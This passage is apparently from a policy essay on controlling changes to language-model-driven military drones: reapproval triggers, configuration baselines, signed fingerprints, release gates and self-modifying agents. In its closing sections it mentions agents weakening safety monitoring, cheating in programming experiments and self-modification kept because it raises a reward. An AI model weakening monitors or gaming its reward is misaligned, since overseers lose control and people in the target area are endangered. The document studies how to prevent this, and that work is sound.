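The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for civilian systems. It excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not directly affect the infantry company's drones.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

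This is clearer than the American directive in one respect, because it judges how substantial a change is by its consequences. A one-line edit can be substantial if it gives the system a new purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. An equivalent military rule would make the unit or contractor that turned C into E responsible for submitting E for review.

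Without a further limit, the allowance for planned changes would be dangerous for weapons, because the drones' owner could list "removal of operator approval" among the foreseen changes to C and argue that E needed no review of its own. The senior officials can approve C and E together, but they should review E as carefully as they would a separate weapon, rather than rely on a sentence about possible future autonomy.

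AI agents may also change in ways that nobody determined in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate. The paper also points out that nobody in the supply chain fully understands how such a system works. The developer knows the model's limits, the company that adapts the model knows the scaffold, and the user knows the task. A plan for the drones written by the contractor alone could miss an effect that appears only after three weeks of field notes.

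### Five possible triggers

Officials could use one of five events as a reapproval trigger, a stated condition that sends a changed weapon back for approval:

1. someone changes any component on a list, such as the model, prompt, permissions or cameras;
2. the choice of target moves from the operator to the model, or the other way;
3. measured behaviour leaves the range that testers found acceptable;
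4. a fixed date arrives;
5. a particular event occurs, such as an incident or the arrival of a new model version.

The table applies four of these to changes in the company's drones. It leaves out the fixed date, which would give "no review until that date" in every row.

| Change | Listed component | Who selects the target | Measured behaviour | Incident or new model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
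| C to E: the operator's choice becomes a ten-second veto | Yes | Yes | Only if a test looks for attacks without an operator's choice | No |
| D to F: "this formation" becomes "any vehicle of this type" | Yes | Yes | Only if the test scenes include other vehicles of that type | No |
| F: a new sentence tells the model to treat unclear vehicles as hostile | Yes | No | Probably | Only after an incident |
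| C: the contractor installs a new model | Yes | No | If results worsen enough | Yes |
| F: the enemy starts to use decoys | No | No | Yes, if someone measures performance in the field | Only after an incident |
| F to C: after a near miss, the operator picks targets again | Yes | Yes, unless the rule covers only gains in autonomy | Perhaps, because attacks become slower | Yes, because of the near miss |

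Reviewing every change to a listed component would catch all of the company's edits to those components. This takes little judgment, because a computer can compare the old and new files. But it would miss changes to parts that nobody listed, and it wouldn't trigger a review when the enemy changes. Requiring a full approval each time would also be far too much work. If the company edited its prompt once a day, officials would face 365 reviews a year for twelve drones. They could take the prompt off the list, but then they would miss the move from D to F. The list is useful for deciding what the company must record.

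A change in who selects the target is the trigger closest to the directive's own categories. A reviewer can often detect it by reading the prompt and the permission code, without running any trials. It would also produce few reviews, since most edits don't change who selects the target. But it would miss changes to how the same selector chooses targets. The model in F already selects the targets, so someone could switch it from tanks to lorries or tell it to treat unclear vehicles as hostile, and this trigger would not apply.

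The trigger also misses changes in how much the operator decides in practice. If an edit shortens the list of suggestions in configuration B, or the operator in C starts to accept every suggestion within a second, the operator still formally makes the choice. The army would have to measure how often operators disagree with the model to find out whether they still decide in practice.

Measured behaviour is the only one of the five triggers that responds directly to what the drones do, whatever the cause. It can reveal a bad edit, an unreliable new model, drift in the scaffold's memory or a successful decoy. It works only if testers measure the right thing, and it may require thousands of trials for each configuration. Measurement is even harder in battle, because nobody may ever learn whether a burnt-out vehicle was a tank or a lorry.

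Good results also don't replace an approval. If E hit fewer civilian vehicles than C, a rule that requires a new approval only when accuracy falls would not apply to E, even though the model now chooses what to attack.

An approval with a fixed expiry date might last a year. Renewing it could reveal unnoticed problems, such as an accumulation of small edits or operators who had lost practice. But a harmful edit made on a random day would remain in use for six months on average before an annual review, or about six and a half weeks before a quarterly one. The army would also pay to review weapons that hadn't changed. The annual review ordered by NSPM-11 would not serve as this renewal, because it covers the directive's text and not individual weapons.

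Events such as incidents and new model versions are easy to monitor. NSPM-11 already requires vendors to get government approval for material changes to a fielded AI system, so somebody in government should know when a new model arrives. But the company's six configurations all use the same model. An incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong and someone has reported it. If every report grounded the drones for a month, some units would stop reporting near misses.

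### When the model gets less autonomy

Moving from F to C returns the decision about each target to a person, but it can create new dangers. The operator must now choose targets for twelve drones, perhaps after months without practice. If the enemy jams the radio link, drones that would have kept attacking in F may stop, leaving troops who relied on them exposed. The new configuration may also be less restrictive than it looks if the requirement to wait for the operator exists only as a sentence in the model's prompt.

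Requiring approval before the change would still be a mistake. After a near miss with a civilian lorry, the commander would have to keep using the dangerous configuration or ground the drones until the paperwork was finished. The ICRC wants users to be able to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, and a rule that delayed a return to human control would work against that. The company should be allowed to switch to C at once and retest afterwards. Having testers check C in advance as a fallback would be safer still.

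This exception needs a strict definition, because a change can reduce autonomy in one respect and increase it in another. A change should count as a reduction only if the new configuration can't make any attack by itself that the approved one couldn't. Halving F's search area would qualify, but not if the same change added fuel lorries to its target list, because the drones could then attack objects they couldn't attack before.

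### Ten small updates

Any limit on measured behaviour also needs a baseline. Suppose the approved version of F misidentifies 1.0 percent of the vehicles it examines, and the officials allow an update to add no more than 0.5 percentage points. The contractor then releases ten updates, each adding 0.1 points.

An approval might allow the drones' error rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points, and each of ten later updates might raise it by 0.1 points. If testers compare each update with the one before, all ten pass, even though the error rate has risen from 1.0 to 2.0 percent, twice the permitted increase. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the drones now misidentify 200 instead of 100. If testers compare each update with the approved version, the sixth update fails with an error rate of 1.6 percent.

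Comparison with the approved version also makes the deterioration easier to detect. The number of independent trials testers need for each version is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 corresponds to 95 percent confidence with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Testers need about 163,000 trials of each version to tell 1.0 percent from 1.1 percent, but about 2,300 to tell 1.0 percent from 2.0 percent. With a realistic number of trials, they could detect the total change but might miss every one of the ten steps.

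The meaning of a prompt can drift in the same way. A soldier might change "tanks" to "armoured vehicles", then to "military vehicles", and finally to "vehicles supporting enemy forces". Each version may seem close to the previous one, but the last could include a civilian lorry carrying food to soldiers. Error rates might not reveal this, since the drones could be identifying their new targets perfectly, so someone has to compare the last prompt with the first.

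The directive rightly compares a modified autonomous weapon with the approved one, but the army could undermine this rule by treating each successful retest as a new approval. Only officials with the authority to approve the weapon should be able to change the configuration baseline, the recorded configuration used for comparison with later changes. But if those officials approved an increase of 0.5 percentage points and reset the baseline each time, three approvals would raise the error rate from 1.0 to 2.5 percent. A fixed ceiling on the error rate, for example 1.5 percent, would prevent this.

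Comparing an update with the previous version is still useful for finding faults. An update that adds 0.4 points may stay within the limit, but an engineer should find out what went wrong before the next one.

### A scheme with four tiers

None of the five triggers is good enough alone, but they can serve different purposes in one scheme. The scheme below combines the FDA's advance plans, the EU's distinction between foreseen and unforeseen changes, the ICRC test's focus on how a weapon selects targets, and McKee and Colclough's idea that a theatre command could review modifications to a centrally reviewed system. No government or published proposal uses the scheme in this form.

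| Tier | Changes it covers | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Changes on a short list that testers have found don't affect attacks | The contractor or unit, which records the change | A new layout for the battery display |
| Retest | Every change that no other tier covers | Testers outside the team that made the change | A new model in C |
| Legal review | New kinds of target, surroundings or effects, and new rules for doubtful cases | A theatre lawyer if the approval includes a plan for the change, otherwise the central office | Operators in C may pick supply lorries as well as tanks |
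| Senior review | The model gains the choice of target, or an autonomous weapon leaves its approved scope, unless the use is exempt | The three senior officials | C to E or D to F for an attack mission |

A change that needs a higher tier of approval would also have to pass the checks for the tiers below, so the officials would see test results and a legal opinion before deciding on E, much as they should under the present directive. If an existing exemption covered E, then E would need a test and a legal review but no senior signatures.

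For each change, the drones' owner would work through these steps:

1. Compare the new configuration with the approved one and record every difference.
2. Request a senior review if the model can now attack something that an operator previously had to choose, or if an autonomous weapon would leave its approved scope. Exempt uses skip this step.
3. Ask a lawyer if the change affects the kinds of target, the surroundings, the weapon's effects or the treatment of doubtful cases.
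4. Retest the weapon unless the only differences are on the short list.
5. If the results fall outside the approved range, return to the last approved configuration and send the change to the next tier.

A test result could move a change to a higher tier but never to a lower one. E would still need approval from the senior officials even if it performed better than C. After an incident, the owner would repeat the tests even if nobody had edited anything. Once a year, someone would compare the current configuration with the baseline to catch combinations of small changes that had passed separately. A reduction in autonomy could take effect immediately and be tested afterward.

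The lawyer's tier is useful because some dangerous edits are obvious to a trained reader. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon meant to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Such a weapon carries a high risk of attacking similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians, whereas a tank is military by nature and much easier to distinguish. A lawyer could therefore object to changing the target from tanks to trucks before anyone ran a test.

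The same applies to the sentence that tells the model to treat unclear vehicles as hostile. Additional Protocol I requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. The United States isn't bound by the protocol, but an American lawyer would still want to know why a weapon's instructions reversed that presumption. A lawyer can read the sentence in a minute, without waiting for a test that might need thousands of vehicles to show how much harm it does.

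Parts of the scheme would require changes to current policy. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review for every modified weapon, so the department would have to define "modified" to exclude routine updates, as McKee and Colclough suggest. The log-only tier would need at least a quick automated check to satisfy the retesting rule in Directive 3000.09, unless a new directive exempted the listed changes.

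The most serious objection to the scheme is that nobody can reliably sort edits to a general-purpose model into tiers by reading them. In the experiments on scaffolds and cheating, one sentence about grading and dropped answer options were associated with large changes in results, yet few reviewers would have placed either edit in a high tier. If a similar edit were on the log-only list, it would go through without a new approval because it looked harmless.

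By default, the owner should keep the list of changes exempt from retesting very short, but this would bring back the delays. An army whose enemy changes decoys every six weeks can't run 163,000 trials on each fix. It could use a quick regression test instead, but that would miss some of the smaller faults. Officials who want fast updates would have to accept some of this risk, and they should state in the approval how much.

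## Controls that keep a fielded system in its approved configuration

A tiered scheme for new approvals works only if someone notices that the weapon has changed. A soldier who edits a prompt may forget to report it, and a contractor who replaces a software library may not think the change worth reporting. Aircraft and missile builders have the same problem with changes to parts and drawings, and they handle it with a practice called configuration management.

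The Defense Standardization Program, which manages the Pentagon's technical standards, describes the aim of configuration management as consistency between a product's essential requirements, the information about its configuration and the product itself. For the infantry company's drones, that means the software running in the command vehicle should match both what the senior officials approved and what the paperwork lists.

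### The defence standards

The US Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) already requires the services and their programme managers to use configuration management and related practices, such as managing technical baselines. The instruction's principles apply to all defence systems "as appropriate", and programmes can tailor them to the way they buy a system.

SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020) contains requirements for hardware and software that a buyer can adapt and write into a contract. It groups them into five functions, which would apply to the drones roughly as follows:

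1. **Planning and management:** the programme office decides which parts of the drones and the scaffold to track, and who may change each one.
2. **Identification:** the office gives every part a name and version, and records the approved combination as the configuration baseline.
3. **Change management:** someone assesses each proposed change, and someone with the authority to do so accepts or rejects it.
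4. **Status accounting:** a running record shows which version each vehicle and drone has, and since when.
5. **Verification and audit:** inspectors check that the equipment matches the record.

The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance*, a handbook for programme managers and engineers, explains how to apply these controls, but it cannot be cited as a requirement.

The instruction and the SAE standard both date from 2020. A contractor used to hardware might list the computer, the radio and the agent program but leave out the prompt, treating it as something the user types. The prompt probably counts as software under the Pentagon's September instruction, but the buyer adapts the requirements for each contract, so it would be safer for the contract to name prompts, permissions and memory.

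### What the baseline has to record

| Item | What to record | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact parameter file, plus settings such as temperature and reasoning level | A contractor installs a new model, or a compressed copy that fits a smaller computer |
| System prompt | The full text, including any template the program fills in | A programmer or soldier edits it |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool's description and code, and which requests run at once, wait for a person or fail | Someone adds a tool or changes one value in a file |
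| Memory and reference data | A frozen starting copy of the notes, maps and vehicle catalogue | The program saves new notes during ordinary use |
| Agent program | The code and every library it depends on | A routine security update replaces a library |
| Operator-approval settings | Who approves what, how long they have, and what happens if they don't answer | An administrator changes a time limit or a default |

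The last row overlaps with permissions but is listed separately because two configurations may differ only in what happens when the operator does not respond. This may be the case for configuration C, in which the operator picks each target, and configuration E, in which the drones attack unless the operator vetoes within ten seconds.

The record also needs to include the hardware, because switching to a cheaper camera can invalidate test results even if the model hasn't changed. Existing practice covers hardware well but is least suited to memory. The usual methods assume that a part stays the same until someone replaces it, but a scaffold that saves notes has a different memory after every mission.

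### Fingerprints and signatures

A digital fingerprint is a number that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. The common method SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line prompt or a complete model. Any edit changes the fingerprint. Changing "hello" to "Hello", for example, changes its first eight characters from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible fingerprints, so an accidental edit has practically no chance of leaving the fingerprint unchanged.

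A fingerprint alone isn't enough, because a person who can change the prompt may also be able to change the record of what its fingerprint should be. A digital signature deals with this. The full procedure for the drones could go like this:

1. The programme office computes a fingerprint for each of the six items, h₁ to h₆.
2. It puts them in a list and computes one fingerprint for the whole list, F = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₆), where H is the fingerprint method.
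3. The office that approves the configuration signs F with a private key, a secret number that only it holds.
4. The computer in the command vehicle holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.
5. When the computer starts, it recomputes all the fingerprints and turns on the weapon-release tool only if they match the signed list.

The check is slow for a large model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, so a computer that reads one gigabyte a second needs more than three minutes to fingerprint it. The prompt and permission files are much smaller, so the program could check them again before every attack.

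Matching hashes show that the listed files are the ones somebody signed. They don't show that the files are any good, and they don't cover files missing from the list. A mismatch shows that a file changed but not what changed, since correcting a spelling mistake and deleting an approval requirement both produce a different hash. A person or another program still has to compare the two versions and decide which tier of review the change needs.

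Officials also have to decide in advance what the drones do after a mismatch. If the drones refuse to work at all, one damaged file could leave the company without them in the middle of a fight. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, which proposes a design for military systems built on commercial models, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a system that shuts down in every such case may be safer than one that carries on, but is still "strategically brittle" without a replacement. For the drones, the replacement could be a signed copy of C, or of configuration A, in which people fly them and the model only writes summaries.

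### Who may release a change

The simplest organisational control is to let one person write a change and require another to release it. For the drones, the contractor's engineer could edit the prompt but would not hold the signing key, so the vehicle would not accept the edit until an official outside the contractor's team signed it. No single person could then move the drones from C to E, deliberately or by mistake.

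The rule guarantees that a second person has agreed to the change, but not that they understood it. An official who signs forty harmless updates a month may well sign the next one without reading it, as operators do when they have too many requests to approve. The second person also has to be independent. The Department of Defense has a senior acquisition official approve the members of its independent technical review teams to keep out influence from the programme office. If the new Autonomous Warfare Command ended up writing, ordering and signing its own updates, both signers would represent the same interest.

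Each tier of review could also have its own key. A test official's key might release a new model in C, while the vehicle would require a key held on behalf of the three senior officials before accepting a configuration that lets the model select targets. The software would then enforce the approval rule even if the engineer did not know about Directive 3000.09.

### Limits on weapon release outside the model

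A fingerprint protects the configuration officials approved, but the model in that configuration can still make mistakes. A separate program or electronic circuit between the model and the weapon can stop some of them. When the model requests an attack, this gate checks a few simple conditions:

- the coordinates are inside the approved area;
- the time is within the approved period;
- the drones have not used up the number of munitions the commander allowed;
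- in C, the operator has selected this particular target.

If any condition is not met, the gate keeps the weapon from firing, whatever text the model produces. The Department of Defense already requires limits on the time and area of an engagement, and such a gate can enforce most of them directly.

The gate is also far easier to test than the model. Engineers can test each condition separately, using values just inside and just outside each limit. If the program is small, they may also be able to prove that no request gets through when a condition fails. These results stay valid after a prompt edit or a change of model, as long as neither the model nor its tools can alter the gate.

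Reid and colleagues place approval checkpoints in the agent program. That is a natural place for them in an office, but contractors update a weapon's agent software often, and each update could change the checkpoints too. A checkpoint on its own small computer would need far fewer updates. Wei and Shu similarly argue that red lines and authorisation thresholds shouldn't exist only in a supplier's prompts or hidden safety layers, and would put them in government-owned software.

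The gate can't distinguish a tank from a lorry, so it doesn't stop attacks on the wrong vehicles if they are inside the approved area during the approved hours. Suppose the model in configuration F, which attacks any vehicle of a given type inside an area, picks ten wrong vehicles in a week, and seven of them meet both conditions. The gate blocks three attacks and allows seven. It also depends on accurate inputs. If jamming gives a drone the wrong position, the gate will apply its rule to that position instead of the real one.

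Wei and Shu go further and would never let a model's output directly trigger an attack. Their rule would allow C, where the officer's choice comes between the model and the weapon, but it would prohibit F, which Directive 3000.09 does not. Supporters of weapons like F would have to rely on the limits on area, time and number.

Wei and Shu's paper is the closest published design to the controls described here. It covers replaceable models, government-owned rules, final authorisation by people, and detailed logs with a quick return to an earlier version. But the design is conceptual, and they don't test it on a working system. No military has publicly confirmed fielding a weapon that uses a general-purpose model, so it is unsurprising that no public account describes such controls on one.

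### A locked set of modes

The drones could also come with a short menu of approved modes. Each mode would be a complete signed configuration with its own prompt, tools, permissions and approval settings. The operator could choose among A, C and perhaps E for defending a base, but couldn't create a new mode or combine parts of existing ones.

Locking a weapon to a menu of three modes reduces the testing needed to 8,985 trials without a failure, at 2,995 per mode. The 51,200 configurations in the earlier example would need 153 million. Locking also helps reviewers answer the directive's question of whether a weapon "has" an autonomous mode, because the menu lists every mode.

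However, the lock has to cover the permissions as well as the prompt. If the operator can still type free text to the model in C, only the permission code reliably prevents an unselected attack. A menu also doesn't stop a tired operator from choosing the wrong mode, or a commander from using E on an attack mission when the approval covers only base defence. The software could ask for a mission type before it unlocked E, but it would have to rely on the answer being true.

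### Logs, staged release and return to an earlier version

Logs are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Wei and Shu would record the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that applied, what people did and the outcome of the action. If the drones also stored the configuration's fingerprint with each attack, an investigator could identify the exact prompt that was running at the time. The Department of Defense already wants the relevant personnel to be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources.

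A log doesn't prevent an attack, and it records what the model received and produced but not necessarily why. The loitering munition that hit the lorry also destroyed any log it carried, so important entries have to reach the vehicle before impact, and jamming may prevent that.

In a staged release, the contractor installs an update in steps, for example first in a simulator, then on one drone without a warhead, then on two armed drones, and only later on all twelve. This limits the damage from a bad update but reliably catches only frequent faults. If the new version attacks the wrong object in one engagement out of ten, fifty trial engagements have about a 99.5 percent chance of revealing at least one failure, but only about a 40 percent chance if it does so in one out of a hundred.

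If a fault appears, the company can return to the last approved version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, says that changes to a scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse than changes to a model's parameters. But the company must have saved every item in the baseline, including the memory, because an old prompt combined with newer notes is an untested configuration. The restored version may also be helpless against the enemy decoys that prompted the update.

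### The monitoring regime

An unchanged weapon can still start to fail. Suppose testers approved F in clear weather, and a storm then covers every vehicle in the desert with pale dust, making farm lorries and tanks look more alike. The drones attack more lorries, even though all the fingerprints match and the gate works as intended.

Before fielding, the three senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures, under paragraph 4.1.d(2) of the directive. Section 3.d requires monitoring for changes in design or environment that call for more tests, so it covers changes to the weapon itself, which paragraph 4.1.d(2) doesn't mention. A weapon's owner therefore needs both kinds of monitoring, and could sensibly run them as one system that tracks the weapon's configuration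 along with its environment, data inputs and use.

For the drones, the regime might track:

- **environment:** terrain, weather, jamming and reports of new decoys;
- **data inputs:** image brightness, camera faults and the share of vehicles the model calls uncertain;
- **use:** which modes the company chooses, how fast operators approve targets and how often they reject one.

Such measurements can give a warning long before anyone has counted the mistakes. If the model normally marks 5 percent of vehicles as uncertain, it should mark about 10 out of 200. If it marks 30 after the storm, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a million, and the company would know within hours that something had changed. It wouldn't know whether the drones were attacking more lorries until someone had checked what each target was. Language models often misstate their own confidence,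 as Reid and colleagues note, so the regime shouldn't depend on that measure alone.

The directive sets no minimum frequency for the checks and no threshold at which a commander must ground the weapon. An owner could probably satisfy the wording with a monthly report, which would be too infrequent to help in a dust storm. The Pentagon's independent test office, whose staff Hegseth cut in 2025, is responsible for the standards on data collection after fielding.

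### When a supplier updates a hosted model

The company runs its model in its own vehicle, so a new version arrives only if someone installs it. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, and the customer sends it text over a network. Hosting is more plausible for planning software at headquarters than for drones that may lose their radio link, but the planning software could still choose the drones' targets.

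The customer can't fingerprint a hosted model because it never has the file. It sees only a version name and has to trust that the name still refers to the same thing. Wei and Shu call this danger "version drift". A supplier may change the model, its safety filters or the conditions of access, and even an improvement can change which mistakes the system makes. Wei and Shu's remedy includes version pinning, which lets the customer choose an exact version and decide when to replace it.

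In the assurance section of NSPM-11, the White House told national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that troops depend on. The requirement also covers the capability to prevent the use of such a system, disable it or degrade it.

The word "capability" makes this stricter than a duty to ask permission. A company that runs the model on its own servers can always change it, even if it promises not to. Taken literally, the clause would require the government to hold the model or control the servers. But agencies may comply "through contractual clauses or other means", and a contract can forbid changes while leaving the supplier able to make them. Agencies will probably accept contracts, at least for less critical software. In its client note *National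 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four policy pillars, including assurance, to become contract requirements.

The customer still needs a way to detect a breach of the contract. It could send the model the same test questions every night and compare the answers. A large change would show up, but a small one could go unnoticed, and answers can vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model. The standard test methods ordered by NSPM-11 are supposed to include methods for "conformity verification", which might eventually give agencies a better check. The officials writing these methods are required to publish them only "where appropriate".

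The clause does not address changes that the government makes itself. A soldier who edits a prompt, a programme office that adds a tool and an army laboratory that retrains a model are neither commercial entities nor adversaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, describes a broader rule, under which no entity, "commercial or otherwise", can modify such a system without prior approval. It also omits the word "materially". This wording might cover the soldier too, but "otherwise" may refer only to adversaries, and the fact sheet is only a summary of the memorandum.

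The government's own changes are therefore subject mainly to Directive 3000.09 and the memorandum's general testing requirement. Wei and Shu's design has a similar gap because it is meant to keep the state in control of its suppliers. It gives the government control of the rules and logs and the power to replace a model, which protects an army from a supplier's surprise update but not against careless updates by the army itself.

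Pinning also delays repairs. If the supplier finds a dangerous fault in the pinned version, the fault stays in the drones until an official approves the fix. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report faults at once, even though it may not repair them without permission.

### When a unit needs to edit the prompt

Soldiers have good reasons to change a drone's instructions during an operation, such as when the search area moves, the mission's end time changes, or a column of refugees appears on a road. Drones would be nearly useless if every such change needed approval from Washington.

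One solution is to divide the prompt into a locked text and a form. The locked text contains the rules for identifying targets and handling doubtful cases. The form has fields for the area, the time, the type of target and places the drones must avoid. Soldiers can fill in the form but can't change the text, and the program rejects any value outside the approved range. With F approved for one type of tank in open desert, the target field would have a single option and the map would stop at the edge of town.

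Unlike free text, a form gives testers a finite number of inputs to test, but that number can still be large. Six types of target, four kinds of terrain and a choice of day or night make 48 combinations. Testing each combination separately with 2,995 trials would take about 144,000 trials in total, so testers would have to group some combinations.

The program should enforce as many of the fields as possible outside the model. If a soldier marks a road that refugees are using as a no-strike zone in the release gate, the change can only block attacks, so a unit can safely make it at any hour. Adding "do not attack vehicles on the northern road" to the prompt might work just as well, but it could also affect how the model treats vehicles on other roads, so it needs a test first.

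Some needs won't fit the form. For example, the enemy may start using a kind of vehicle that isn't on the list. For these cases, the approval could let a theatre commander release an edit from a prepared set after a quick regression test and with a lawyer's advice. The edit would expire after 48 hours unless testers had confirmed it, because emergency fixes otherwise tend to become permanent. An edit that lets the model choose targets an operator previously had to choose would still need approval from the three senior officials or a waiver.

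A form also doesn't check the soldier's judgment. If a soldier enters the wrong valley, the configuration is still valid and the system will attack there. If the form is too rigid, units will look for ways around it, so the programme office should treat frequent requests for a missing field as a design fault.

### When an agent rewrites its own instructions or memory

In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a model's parameters plus a scaffold. An agent improves itself when it obtains and commits an update to either or both. The update may be a rewritten prompt, a saved note, a new tool or a change to the model itself. They report that self-improving agents are moving from research into real products.

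For a weapon, the first committed update causes a problem because the officials signed the fingerprint of version 0, which version 1 doesn't match. If the vehicle enforces the signature, the drones lose their weapon-release tool as soon as they learn anything. If the programme office leaves the memory off the signed list to avoid this, the drones can become very different from the tested version and still pass every check.

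The agent could save a proposed improvement, such as a note that the enemy's inflatable tanks leave no tracks, but only a person could commit it, after the same test and signature as any other change. This keeps the baseline intact but makes the drones slower to learn. If each of the twelve drones proposed five notes a day, someone would have to read 60 every evening, and a decoy that fooled one drone in the morning could fool the rest in the afternoon.

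The agent needs some memory during a mission to track which vehicles it has already examined. The program can keep those notes until the mission ends and then restore the signed copy. This prevents drift between missions, but behaviour can still change during a long one. In the experiments on cheating among programming agents, a single shared file changed what most of them did. Limiting the size of the working memory and what drones may share would reduce the risk, and testers could run full-length missions to measure the remaining risk.

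The value of an automatic return to an earlier version as a safeguard depends entirely on the reward used to judge changes. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to work in the 1990s by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose method undid a program's changes to itself if they had not increased its long-term rate of reward. If the drones' score counts destroyed vehicles, a note that makes them less careful about identification could raise the score and be kept. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to remove bad rules.

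The release gate, the signing key, the logs and the monitoring software should be out of the agent's reach, with no tool that can write to them. OpenAI has described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, which is a reason to enforce this separation through access rights rather than a sentence in the prompt. With those parts protected, an agent that rewrote its own notes could still choose its targets badly, but it couldn't enlarge its operating area, extend the mission or remove the requirement for operator approval.
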